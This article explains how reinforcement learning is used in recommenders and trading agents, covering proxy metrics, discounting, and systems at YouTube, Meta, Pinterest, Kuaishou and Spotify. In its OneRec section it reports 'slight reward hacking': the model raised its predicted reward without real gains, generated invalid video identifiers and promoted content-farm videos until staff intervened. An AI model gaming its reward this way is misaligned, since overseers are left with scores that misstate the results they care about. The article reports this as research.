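# Reinforcement learning in recommendation and trading systems: delayed rewards and the risk of optimising the wrong metric

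## Recommenders, trading agents and the reward they are trained on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Researchers have used it to play backgammon and Go and to control robots. Companies and academics have also applied it to choosing what to show people online and to buying and selling in financial markets.

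In both recommendation and trading, the outcomes people want arrive late and are hard to measure. A video service wants its users to still value it next year. A fund wants sound returns in both good and bad markets, and regulators want the market to stay orderly. But the program's reward is usually something available sooner, such as a click, minutes watched or the day's profit.

### What the two systems do

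A recommender system, or recommender, selects a few items (videos, posts, products) from a large stock to show a particular user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual design, pieced together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses quick, rough methods to cut the rest to perhaps 500 plausible items. At YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more accurate model then scores each candidate for that user at that moment, and the system sorts the candidates by score.

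A last step, re-ranking, adjusts the order so that the top of the list is not ten versions of one story. This is done partly because a less varied feed may hold people's attention better at first but make the service worse for them in the long run, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out.

A trading agent is a program that decides when to buy or sell, how much, and at what price. Many exchanges match trades through an order book, a running list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks). An agent can add its own offer to the list and wait, at the risk that nobody takes it, or it can trade immediately against the offers already there, which uses them up. Suppose the best bids for a share are 1,000 at $20.00, 1,000 at $19.99 and 1,000 at $19.98. An agent that immediately sells 3,000 shares gets $19.99 on average and leaves the best bid below $19.98.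 Market impact is the change in price that a trader's own trades cause. It may fade as new bids arrive, or it may last.

An agent with a large holding to sell therefore makes a series of linked choices, because each sale changes the price of the next. A recommender's choices are also linked, though less visibly, because the video someone watches now affects what they want to watch next and whether they open the app tomorrow.

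### State, action, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, a program works through a series of steps. At each step it observes a state, which is whatever it knows about the situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the image-sharing service Pinterest, sets up recommendation this way. The state combines a numerical summary of the user's interests with the last several items the user saw and the response to each. The action is to recommend one item out of hundreds of millions. The reward reflects the user's feedback, such as saving the item, hiding it or leaving. For an agent selling shares, the state might include the number of shares left, the time left and the current order book. The action is an order, and the reward is some measure of the money it brings in.

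A policy is the rule by which the program chooses an action in each state. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and in that total later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

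A value function estimates how large this sum will be, on average, from a given state or from a given action in that state. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one, and when γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

Designers discount future rewards for practical reasons. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite even if the process never ends, and because distant rewards are noisy, giving them little weight makes learning steadier. But it also makes the agent less likely to choose actions whose benefits come much later.

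### Two items

A hypothetical service can show a user item A on every visit or item B on every visit. Item A holds the user for 10 minutes per visit, with an 80% chance that they return, while item B holds them for 8 minutes, with a 90% chance. A user who doesn't return after a visit never comes back. The expected number of visits is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 with A and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 with B, so a user spends on average 50 minutes in total on A and 80 on B.

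Discounting changes these totals to 10/(1 − 0.8γ) for A and 8/(1 − 0.9γ) for B:

| Discount factor per visit | Discounted minutes, A | Discounted minutes, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| 0.769 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 0.9 | 35.7 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 80.0 |

The totals are equal at γ = 10/13, or about 0.77. Below that value, even a system with unlimited data and no estimation error chooses A, because A has the higher total, which is what the system maximises.

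The table discounts once per visit, but a recommender may well discount once per item, which makes the 0.77 threshold harder to meet than it may look. If a visit consists of 50 short videos and γ is 0.99 per video, the next visit is weighted by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and A wins again. B comes out ahead only if γ exceeds roughly 0.995 per video. Some designs leave out the next visit entirely. Ben Ayed and colleagues aim at satisfaction within a session and end the sum when the user leaves, so a return the following day adds nothing to it.

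### The goal and the proxy

A better discount factor would fix this example only because the example assumes that minutes are the goal. In a real service, minutes are a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of their real goal.

Recommenders and trading agents are trained on proxies because the real goal is noisy and slow to observe. Retention, meaning whether and how often users come back, is closer to lasting value than a click is, but it may take weeks to observe, and most changes to a recommender move it very little. By the standard sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power), telling a return rate of 80% from one of 80.1% takes about 2.5 million users in each group. Watch time is available for every item within the same visit, so the system learns from that instead, and optimising for it widens any gap between watch time and the goal. Weak optimisation mostly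 selects videos that people value, but stronger optimisation also selects for anything else that lengthens viewing, such as padding and cliffhangers. Optimising for daily profit can likewise select trading strategies that earn a little each day by taking on the risk of a rare, large loss.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, generalises this observation: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People choose a measure because it correlates with what they want, but pressure to raise it changes the behaviour that produced the correlation, which may then no longer hold.

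Proxies remain normal practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, approximates long-term user value with rewards drawn from near-term behaviour. One reward is a discounted sum of the user's later actions in the session, such as saves and long clicks, while others penalise patterns that predict poor long-term outcomes. These rewards are a more careful proxy than clicks, but they still depend on near-term behaviour continuing to predict long-term behaviour once the system optimises for it. Doing without proxies is difficult. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what social media recommenders should optimise for if not engagement (recorded activity such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares), and note that a rule against bad content does not help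 choose among the remaining items.

### Three kinds of system behind "the algorithm"

Most large recommenders do not use reinforcement learning to choose what they show. They use engagement ranking. Models trained on past behaviour predict how likely this user is to like, share or reply to a given item, and a formula adds the predictions up, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(reply) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

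Thorburn and colleagues found this structure at every major news and social media platform that had disclosed enough information, usually with extra terms that lower the ranking of low-quality material.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, published its working weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20, or 40 times as much as a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the same code, lists negative weights of −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the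 model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012.

People at the company choose these weights and keep changing them. When Twitter first released its code, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that platforms often do this. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest release, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and the penalty for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72.

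A ranking by predicted minutes alone would choose item A in the example above. The staff could add a term for the predicted chance of return, and B would overtake A once the weight on that term passed 20 minutes. The right weight is 80 minutes, the time a returning user can still be expected to spend with B, but the staff aren't given that figure. Some platforms, including Google and LinkedIn according to Thorburn and colleagues, search automatically for weights that improve retention or another overriding metric. An engagement ranking can therefore include a long-term aim without reinforcement learning.

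A bandit also maximises the immediate reward of each choice, but it explores as well, sometimes showing an item of uncertain appeal to learn how people respond. *Deep reinforcement learning for search, recommendation, and online advertising* (2018) describes an early news algorithm, LinUCB, that selected articles in this way to maximise total clicks. A bandit ignores, however, any effect of today's article on how the reader behaves tomorrow. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) argues that bandit methods treat a user's interests as fixed or slowly drifting, an assumption that does not hold in a feed that responds to every swipe. Exploration is still useful, because a recommender that learns only from what it already shows can keep repeating the same choices. But a bandit given items A and B would only become more certain that A holds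 people for 10 minutes, and would keep choosing it.

Reinforcement learning proper also counts the rewards from later steps. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction, separating bandits and ordinary prediction, which optimise immediate engagement, from methods that include the downstream effects of a recommendation. In the two-item example, the value function would supply the missing 80 if the discount factor were high enough and the data good enough, but it would not improve the choice of what to count. The reward in *RecoMind* is a weighted sum of predicted user actions, the same kind of formula as X's score, so moving to reinforcement learning lengthens the horizon without changing how the weights are chosen. In 2025, Ben Ayed and colleagues still described live use at the scale of the largest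 services as scarce.

One product can contain more than one of these methods. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's August code, the code included a bandit for trying out little-seen posts, but it was off by default.

These distinctions matter when someone blames "the algorithm" for a harm. In 2026, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* described research which found that X's feed put engagement above all else and showed users material that angered them. The code that X published in August ranks posts by weighted predictions. If that code is a fair guide to the system in the study, the finding is evidence about the choice of signals and weights, but it cannot show that a program learned to make people angry now to get more activity later. A policy that maximises rewards over many steps could learn this because its total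 reward depends on the user's future state, for which an engagement ranking has no term. An engagement ranking can still change people as a side effect, particularly when its models retrain on behaviour that the ranking helped to produce.

The remedies therefore differ. A company can lower the weight on replies in an afternoon, but fixing a policy that has learned to increase its reward through its effects on users may require a different reward, a shorter horizon or limits on what the policy can do. Some of the harm may also have little to do with ranking. Stray and colleagues warn that the effects of a recommender are hard to separate from those of what users themselves create, seek out and share.

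## How recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning

Companies train recommenders mostly on logs of what earlier versions of the system showed and what users did next, because the only sure way to find out how someone responds to a video is to show it to them. A program that learns Go, by contrast, can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Google, Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou have all published live tests of recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the difference between their methods is in how they handle the shortage of new data.

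### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential early system at YouTube, which applied reinforcement learning to one of the site's many candidate generators. A separate ranking model still chose the final order on the homepage and in the side panel, so the learned policy influenced which videos were considered but did not decide what users saw.

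A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, condenses the user's history of videos, clicks and watch times into a list of numbers, the state s. The policy π(a|s) then assigns a probability to each of several million videos. The immediate reward reflects various user activities and is zero for a video that the user did not click. The total reward R for a recommendation adds up the rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours, so it does not count whether the user returns the following week.

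REINFORCE is a training algorithm from 1992. For each recorded recommendation, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that most increases the (log) probability of recommending a. Training thus makes each recorded action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The derivation assumes that the policy in training also chose the recorded actions. At YouTube it had not: the logs were hours old, and other recommenders with quite different policies had produced many of the entries.

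Chen and colleagues showed the harm this does in a small simulation with ten items, where recommending item i gives a reward of i. The old policy favours low-reward items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Uncorrected training converges on a policy that recommends each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. Item 10 has ten times the reward of item 1 but was shown a tenth as often, so the new policy recommends the best and worst items equally, about 4.5% of the time each. It recommends items 5 and 6 most often, at 13.6% each.

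The remedy is to multiply each recorded example by a correction weight,

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where β(a|s) is the probability that the old policy would have chosen the same item. If the new policy would show a video 10% of the time and the old one showed it 1% of the time, each record of it counts ten times. With this weight, training in the simulation converges on item 10.

An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later steps and adjust for the different states that the two policies reach. Such products can grow quickly (ten ratios of 2 make 1,024), and a few records would then dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step, which introduced a small bias but made learning steadier, and capped it at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%. They also had to estimate β, because the logs mixed the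 choices of several systems they did not control. To do this, they trained a second output of the same network to predict what those systems would pick.

YouTube shows several videos at once, which calls for another adjustment. The weight above trains a policy to find the single best item, and it tends to put nearly all the probability there. If the system instead draws K times from π, the chance that item a makes it onto the page is 1 − (1 − π(a|s))^K. Training for that chance multiplies the update by its derivative,

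K(1 − π(a|s))^(K−1)

With K = 16, this factor is about 13.8 for an item with a probability of 1%, 3.3 at 10% and 0.0005 at 50%. Training therefore raises a good item's probability quickly until the item is likely to appear, then almost stops, which leaves probability for other good items. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one item on the page and that an item's return does not depend on its neighbours. In a simulation with two slots, one item worth 10, one worth 9 and eight worth 1, the ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the best item. The top-K version split it between the best two, roughly 60 to 40 according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

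The team tested the components in turn on live traffic:

| Change tested | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data from randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not given |
| Correction weight π/β | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K factor, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The randomised recommendations came from only 5% of users, so the first figure may understate the benefit of exploration. The correction weight also nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks, which suggests the old system had kept nominating some videos largely because it had nominated them before. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the gains do not add up to a total, because each improved system became the control for the next test.

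The experiments show that some ways of learning from logs work better than others. But both groups in every test used the same reward function, so the experiments do not show whether adding up rewards over several hours works better than counting only the immediate reward. It is also unclear what the metrics mean for users. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos viewed as a sign of greater enjoyment, then counted the top-K factor as an improvement because watch time rose, although videos viewed fell slightly. Either reading could be right, but the team reported no direct measure of enjoyment.

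### SlateQ and the value of a page

The top-K factor assumes that the items on a page of recommendations hardly interact. But they compete for the same click, so adding an attractive item takes clicks from the others. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), from another Google project, models this competition. Its method, SlateQ, learns a value function for whole pages, or slates.

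Treating each possible page as a separate action fails because there are too many pages. Choosing ten items from 500 candidates gives about 2.5 × 10²⁰ different pages, even ignoring order. No service could show each page even once, and learning a page's value would require showing it many times.

SlateQ gets round this with two assumptions. A user picks at most one item from a page, and both the reward and the user's next state depend only on the item picked. The value of page A in state s is then

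Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

where the sum runs over the items on the page plus the option of choosing nothing. P(i|s, A) is the chance that the user picks item i from that page, and Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value if they do. The system now needs to learn values only for items, and most recommenders already have a model that predicts clicks.

Suppose a page has two slots, and a user picks one of the two items or nothing, with probability proportional to each option's appeal. A sensational clip has appeal 3 and long-term value 10, a documentary has appeal 1 and value 40, and a lecture has appeal 1 and value 30. Choosing nothing has appeal 1 and value 0. A page with the clip and the documentary has an expected long-term value of (3 × 10 + 1 × 40)/5 = 14, while a page with the documentary and the lecture has one of (40 + 30)/3, or about 23. The page is better without the clip, even though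 users are most likely to click it, because it draws clicks away from items with higher long-term value.

To learn Q̄, the system uses temporal-difference learning, which corrects one prediction with a later one. When a user watches item i and afterwards sees a new page A′ in state s′, the estimate for i moves towards

r + γ Σ P(j|s′, A′) × Q̄(s′, j)

The training target is the engagement just observed plus the discounted predicted value of the next page, so the system can learn from pairs of consecutive visits without waiting for later ones. The variant that Google tested live is called SARSA, after the sequence it learns from (state, action, reward, state, action). It estimates values assuming that the current policy will make the later choices. To choose what to show, the system multiplies each candidate's appeal by its long-term value and picks the items with the highest scores.

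In a simulation with 20 items and three items per page, learning a separate value for each of the 1,140 possible pages raised total engagement by 2.2% over random choice. SlateQ raised it by 6.3% in about a sixth of the training time, though the items it recommended had slightly lower average quality on the simulator's scale. SlateQ also beat a recommender that optimised only immediate engagement when simulated users scanned the page from top to bottom, even though SlateQ is based on a different model of how users choose.

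Ie and colleagues then ran SlateQ on the YouTube homepage for three weeks with a small fraction of users. In the ranking formula, they replaced predicted immediate engagement with predicted long-term engagement and left the other terms unchanged. They counted rewards for a limited number of days, which Google did not disclose, and discounted them by the time between visits rather than the number of items. Engagement rose consistently and significantly, but the team showed the size of the increase only in a chart.

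This is better evidence for looking ahead than the REINFORCE tests provide. The control was the production model, which used the same network structure and inputs but was optimised for immediate engagement, so the main difference was the horizon. But the team measured engagement, which was also what SlateQ maximised. A system that increased the time people spent on YouTube without serving them any better would have passed the same test.

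### One step of improvement at Meta

Meta's researchers had less freedom to change their system, because it uses an auction to choose recommendations. Advertisers bid to show items to a user. The system multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a conversion, such as a purchase or a subscription, and shows the item with the highest score. This score, f(s, a), reflects the immediate value of showing the item.

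In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, the Meta team added an estimate of later conversions. The reward is 1 for a conversion and 0 for anything else. Using SARSA on logs from the existing auction, a neural network learns Q(s, a), the expected discounted number of conversions if the system shows item a now and the old auction makes every choice afterwards. The new system picks the item with the highest value of

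(1 − α) × f(s, a) + α × Q(s, a)

The team set α to 0.96, but the two terms are on different scales, and the learned term made up less than 8% of the combined score. The company kept that share small to stay close to the auction, which earns money.

This is a one-step policy improvement. The old auction's choice already has the highest f, so the new formula can prefer another item only if that item's Q is higher by enough to make up for its lower f. If Q is exact, each changed choice raises expected conversions, so the new policy does at least as well as the old one from any starting state. Full policy iteration would then re-estimate Q under the new policy and repeat until nothing improved. Meta's single step gives up some possible gain, but its Q is easier to estimate from the logs because they come from the same policy whose value the network estimates.

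The system keeps about two weeks of each user's interactions, so Q covers conversions over 14 days. The researchers equate this window with a daily discount factor of about 0.8, which would make a conversion a week away count for about 21% of one today. In a six-week test with 40 million users in each group, conversions rose by 4–10%, while the number of items shown stayed about the same.

Some of that gain may not come from considering future conversions. Q includes immediate conversions as well as later ones and, unlike f, ignores bid size. Adding Q to the score therefore shifts weight from bids to conversions, and the test measured conversions. A third group, with a Q that counted only immediate conversions, would have separated the two effects. The researchers also use conversions as a proxy for long-run engagement, though a purchase is at best weak evidence that a user values the service.

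### Letting a model stand in for the user

A company can also avoid some of the problems with logs by training against a model of its users. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest turned the company's existing prediction model into a simulator. The agent recommends an item, the model predicts the user's response, the simulator adds both to the user's history, and the cycle repeats until the session ends. They trained the policy with Q-learning, which resembles SARSA except that its target uses the estimated value of the best available next action instead of the one actually taken. Nearly all of the 100 million items are irrelevant to a given user, so the agent explores among those with the highest estimated values instead of choosing purely at random.

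In a live test on a video platform, the policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, though watching for ten seconds is weak evidence of satisfaction. In sessions with at least ten interactions, it increased session depth by 4.71%. These figures are far larger than YouTube's, but the platforms and measures differ too much to compare the methods.

The weak point of this approach is the prediction model. Simulated users respond according to its predictions of what real users would enjoy, so if it overrates some kind of video, the agent learns to recommend more of it. Ben Ayed and colleagues regard the tie to the existing model as a safeguard, since it keeps the new policy near familiar behaviour. That is reasonable, but the agent also learns the existing model's mistakes.

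### Generative recommenders

Kuaishou's OneRec is the largest disclosed use of a reward model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the system replaces the usual stages of candidate generation and ranking with one generative model. Each video has an identifier made of three codes, from coarse to fine, and the model generates the codes in order, much as a language model generates text.

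OneRec first learns from logs to predict which videos users go on to watch. On its own, this would mostly teach it to imitate the older system that chose those videos. Reinforcement learning lets it try videos the older system did not pick. For a sample of users, the model generates 512 recommendations per user, and a separate reward model scores each one. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the model more likely to recommend videos that scored above average and less likely to recommend the others. This is a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is also used to train language models.

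OneRec's score, called P-Score, comes from a network trained to predict clicks, likes, long views and other responses, and to combine them differently for each user. It rates each video separately and does not count what the user does afterwards. In effect, the discount factor is 0, so although OneRec uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, it optimises only the immediate reward, as a bandit does.

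Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that OneRec and OxygenREC, another generative recommender, align the recommender with its reward model rather than optimise long-term reward. They add that in OneRec-Think, a successor to OneRec that reasons in words, reinforcement learning mostly serves to predict the user's next interaction.

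Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic in its main app and a lighter version, which together have 400 million daily users. The model trained with reinforcement learning roughly matched the old system on time spent (+0.01% and +0.06% in the two apps respectively), while likes fell by 2.00% and 2.64%. Kuaishou's headline gains in time spent, 0.54% and 1.24%, appeared only when the reward model also selected among the generated videos at serving time. In a separate comparison of OneRec with and without P-Score training, reinforcement learning raised time spent by 0.26% and 0.22%. These gains are modest, but Kuaishou treats a change of 0.1% as significant.

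The *OneRec Technical Report* describes experiments that used a simpler reward, the predicted chance that a user would view the video. When the model generated 32 candidates per request, watch time was 3.17% higher than under the old system, but users viewed 9.87% fewer videos. Without reinforcement learning, the same model had raised watch time by 1.62% and reduced videos viewed by 4.18%. The team warned that this reward could improve the duration figures without making the recommendations better.

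In another experiment, the current model, rather than an earlier frozen copy, generated the videos for training. The predicted reward rose by 5.6%, but the gain in time spent in the app over the old system barely changed, from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team blamed a poorly chosen reward and "slight reward hacking", which means scoring well on the reward without producing the result it stands for.

Training also produced side effects that P-Score did not penalise. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the identifiers the model generated matched no real video, until the team added a reward for valid ones. OneRec also showed far more material from content farms, which repost and recut other people's videos, unless staff filtered it out. The team lowered the reward for such videos once their share passed a set level, which cut their exposure by 9.59% while watch time stayed stable. This simple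 fix relied on staff noticing the problem and being able to label the videos.

Training stability remains a research problem at Kuaishou. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, November 2026), from Kuaishou and the University of Science and Technology of China, traces part of the problem to a ratio much like the one YouTube had to cap. The ratio is an item's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. If a low-scoring item has become much more likely since it was generated, GRPO lowers its probability with a force that grows with the ratio without limit, so a few such items can dominate training. The paper proposes updates with a fixed bound. The researchers tested these on public datasets rather than live users, and their reward too covers only the next item.

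### Horizons and disclosed use in 2026

The systems described so far differ widely in how far ahead they look:

| System | Reward | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OneRec | predicted responses to one video | none beyond that video |
| RecoMind | weighted sum of predicted responses | one session |
| YouTube candidate generator | mix of user activities | 4–10 hours |
| SlateQ | engagement | up to N days, N undisclosed |
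| Meta's auction system | conversions | 14 days |

Only SlateQ and Meta's system can credit a recommendation with anything that happens the next day, and Meta's does so only if the user buys or signs up for something. Spotify and Kuaishou have built separate systems to increase retention. As far as the companies have described them, none of the rewards in the table depends on asking users whether they were satisfied.

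Researchers are still trying to train recommenders on longer-term rewards. Matveev and colleagues, most of them at the Russian company AI VK, train a music recommender on whole listening sessions, with a reward of 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played. Their correction multiplies the ratios π/β for several consecutive steps, whereas YouTube's kept only one ratio. On a public dataset, they estimate that their recommender gets a higher total reward per session than models trained to predict the next track. But they tested it only offline, and the estimates depend partly on a model of how listeners would have responded.

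Kuaishou has disclosed the most about live use. In mid-2025 OneRec handled about 25% of requests in the main Kuaishou feeds and all requests in the company's local services section. *KUAISHOU Explorer LLM-Rec Challenge 2026* (2026) cites later reports on OneRec-V2 and on related generative systems for live streaming and shopping.

The evidence for the American companies is older or narrower. Google put the top-K version into production at YouTube, but its two papers date from 2019, so they cannot show what the site runs now. Meta and Pinterest have published successful live tests, but these don't establish that either company uses its system permanently. X's published code is for engagement ranking. If a company has released neither code nor test results, outsiders cannot tell whether its recommender uses reinforcement learning. Even if the company says it does, they still would not know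 whether the system plans over two weeks, like Meta's, or scores one video at a time, like OneRec.

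## Crediting a recommendation with what happens weeks later

Someone who tries a podcast because Spotify recommended it may still be listening to it two months later. Most of the recommenders described so far would credit the recommendation only with what the user did in the first few hours, and Meta's would include the first two weeks. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a Spotify system that includes the first 60 days. They name measurement, attribution and coordination as the three difficulties that keep most companies on shorter horizons.

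### Why long horizons are hard

The effect of one recommendation is hard to measure because each recommendation is a tiny part of two months of behaviour. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifelong health.

Some illustrative numbers show the scale of the problem. Suppose that total listening over 60 days varies between users with a standard deviation of 1,000 minutes, and that recommending one podcast instead of another adds 1 minute on average. A standard test (5% significance, 80% power) needs about

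n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

users in each group, where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. Here that comes to about 16 million. Such a test would compare just two podcasts for the average user, and a recommender has to choose among thousands for each kind of user.

Testing a whole policy is easier because its effects add up. If a new policy made 100 such recommendations to each user and each added a minute, the total difference would be 100 minutes per user, and about 1,600 users per group would be enough to detect it. So a company can learn that a policy works without knowing which of its choices helped.

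Retention is hard to measure even for whole policies. *SWIM* (2026) describes a week-long test of a new re-ranking model on 5% of traffic in Kuaishou's main feed. Time in the app rose by 0.351%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27% to 0.42%. A seven-day retention measure rose by 0.048%, with an interval of 0.01% to 0.09%, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

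Attribution means deciding which recommendation deserves credit for a good outcome. A listener may discover a podcast through search, see it again on the home screen a week later and then hear an episode in a mixed playlist. The first recommendation may have been valuable only because later ones showed the podcast again. People also return for unrelated reasons. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) point out in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a paper from Pinterest, that if a user comes back with a completely different purpose, the earlier session should get no credit for the visit.

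Coordination is a problem because a long-term goal depends on the home page, search and playlists together, but different teams run them and each team optimises its own immediate results.

### Spotify's habit model

Maystre and colleagues hypothesise that recommendations do lasting good by helping people form habits with particular items, such as a podcast that someone plays every week. Their system therefore estimates only how a recommendation changes listening to the recommended show over the 60 days. The reward is 1 for each day the user listens to that show.

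To track a habit, the system keeps a content-relationship state, a short numerical summary of one user's history with one show. Each number z in it is a moving average, which the system updates daily:

new z = αz + (1 − α) × (1 if the user listened that day, otherwise 0)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older days lose weight in the average. The state holds several averages with different values of α, which together distinguish a new listener from a regular listener who has stopped. With α = 0.5 and α = 0.9, the averages are 0.5 and 0.1 for someone who listened for the first time yesterday, and about 0.001 and 0.35 for someone who listened every day for months but stopped ten days ago.

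The second component is a "stickiness" model, a value function for a single show. It estimates V(z), the number of future days on which a user with given tastes and relationship state z will listen to the show. The long-term value of recommending the show today is then

[P(listen if recommended) − P(listen if not)] × [1 + γV(z⁺) − γV(z⁻)]

where z⁺ is the user's state after listening today and z⁻ the state after not listening. The first bracket is how much the recommendation raises the chance of a listen today. The second is how many extra days of listening that listen leads to, including today.

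This formula, from Spotify, addresses the attribution problem by crediting a recommendation only for the change it makes. Promoting a daily news podcast to someone who already plays it every morning therefore earns almost no credit.

For shows that a user has never heard, the formula becomes simpler. Spotify chose shows for one group of users but did not display the recommendations, and these users were about a tenth as likely to discover the shows as users who saw them. The company therefore treated both subtracted terms as zero. It also replaced the discount factor with a fixed 60-day window, which left

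score = P(listen) × (1 + stickiness)

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a comedy show and, after trying it, would return on one later day on average. The same user has a 6% chance of trying a history show but would return on five later days on average. A system that maximises immediate listening picks the comedy. Spotify's system multiplies the chance of trying each show by the expected number of listening days, including the first. The comedy scores 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and the history show scores 0.06 × 6 = 0.36, so Spotify's system picks the history show.

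Spotify estimates a show's stickiness using data from everyone who discovered it at least 60 days ago, anywhere in the app. It fits a linear formula that predicts from listeners' tastes how many days they came back to the show. Pooling discoveries from search, playlists and the home page provides far more data than any one part of the app. It also makes coordination easier, because each team keeps its own model of immediate responses while a central team maintains the stickiness models that all of them can use.

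The teams still do not plan together. Each changes its own part of the system and assumes the rest will stay the same, as in Meta's one-step improvement. Stickiness partly reflects how often the current app reminds people of a show they have tried, so the estimates could go out of date if another team changed those reminders.

The formula for the value of a recommendation is exact only under several assumptions:

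- **No indirect effects.** If the system does not recommend a show, future listening to that show does not depend on which other show it recommends instead.
- **The route does not matter.** A recommendation affects later listening only through the relationship state, so someone who finds a show through a banner will listen as much as someone who searched for it.
- **Days count, minutes do not.** Five minutes of listening and two hours earn the same reward.
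- **The summary is sufficient.** The user's tastes, current context and relationship state contain everything relevant to the prediction.

The underlying theory also gives every user a fixed daily chance of leaving Spotify for good, whatever the system recommends.

### Spotify's live tests

The first test ran for a week in 12 countries. A banner on the home screen recommended one show to each user, chosen from the 3 to 74 Spotify originals that editors had picked for that country. Spotify compared its usual policy, which maximised the chance of an immediate listen, with three long-term policies, then followed users for 60 days. For 37% of users, all four policies picked the same show. Among the rest, the personalised long-term policy increased time spent on the recommended show by 81% and the number of days people played it by 32%. Fewer people tried the recommended show, as one would expect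 from a policy that gives up some first listens for longer-term listening.

The median also rose by more than 80%, so the result did not come from a few devoted listeners. The test compares horizons more cleanly than Meta's, because the old and new policies used the same predictions of immediate listening and differed only in the stickiness term. It also supported the assumption about routes, because the model had learned from discoveries across the app and its predictions closely matched what people did after finding a show through the banner.

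But the 81% applies only to the recommended show. Maystre and colleagues could not detect a difference in total podcast listening between the two policies, even with 2.56 million recommendations. The test therefore cannot show whether people spent more time on podcasts or moved time from one podcast to another.

The claim that Spotify's method needs 120,000 times less data also comes from this comparison. Estimating a policy's value from total podcast listening gave a standard error more than 350 times larger than estimating it from first listens and stickiness. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the smaller error using total listening would take about 350², or more than 120,000, times as many recommendations. Part of the reduction in data comes from ignoring unrelated listening, and part from using 7,000 past discoveries per policy to estimate stickiness.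 The two approaches estimate the same quantity only if the assumptions hold; if they fail, the habit model's estimate is wrong despite its small standard error.

The second test was larger and measured more of users' behaviour. For nine weeks, Spotify changed the order of a row of suggested podcasts near the top of the home screen, with tens of thousands of shows eligible. In the eighth week, users who saw the long-term ranking spent 1.7% more time on podcasts overall. In the first six weeks, they spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered podcasts, and 5.4% more of them made a lasting discovery, defined as a show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The effect took many weeks to develop, so a short test would have understated it.

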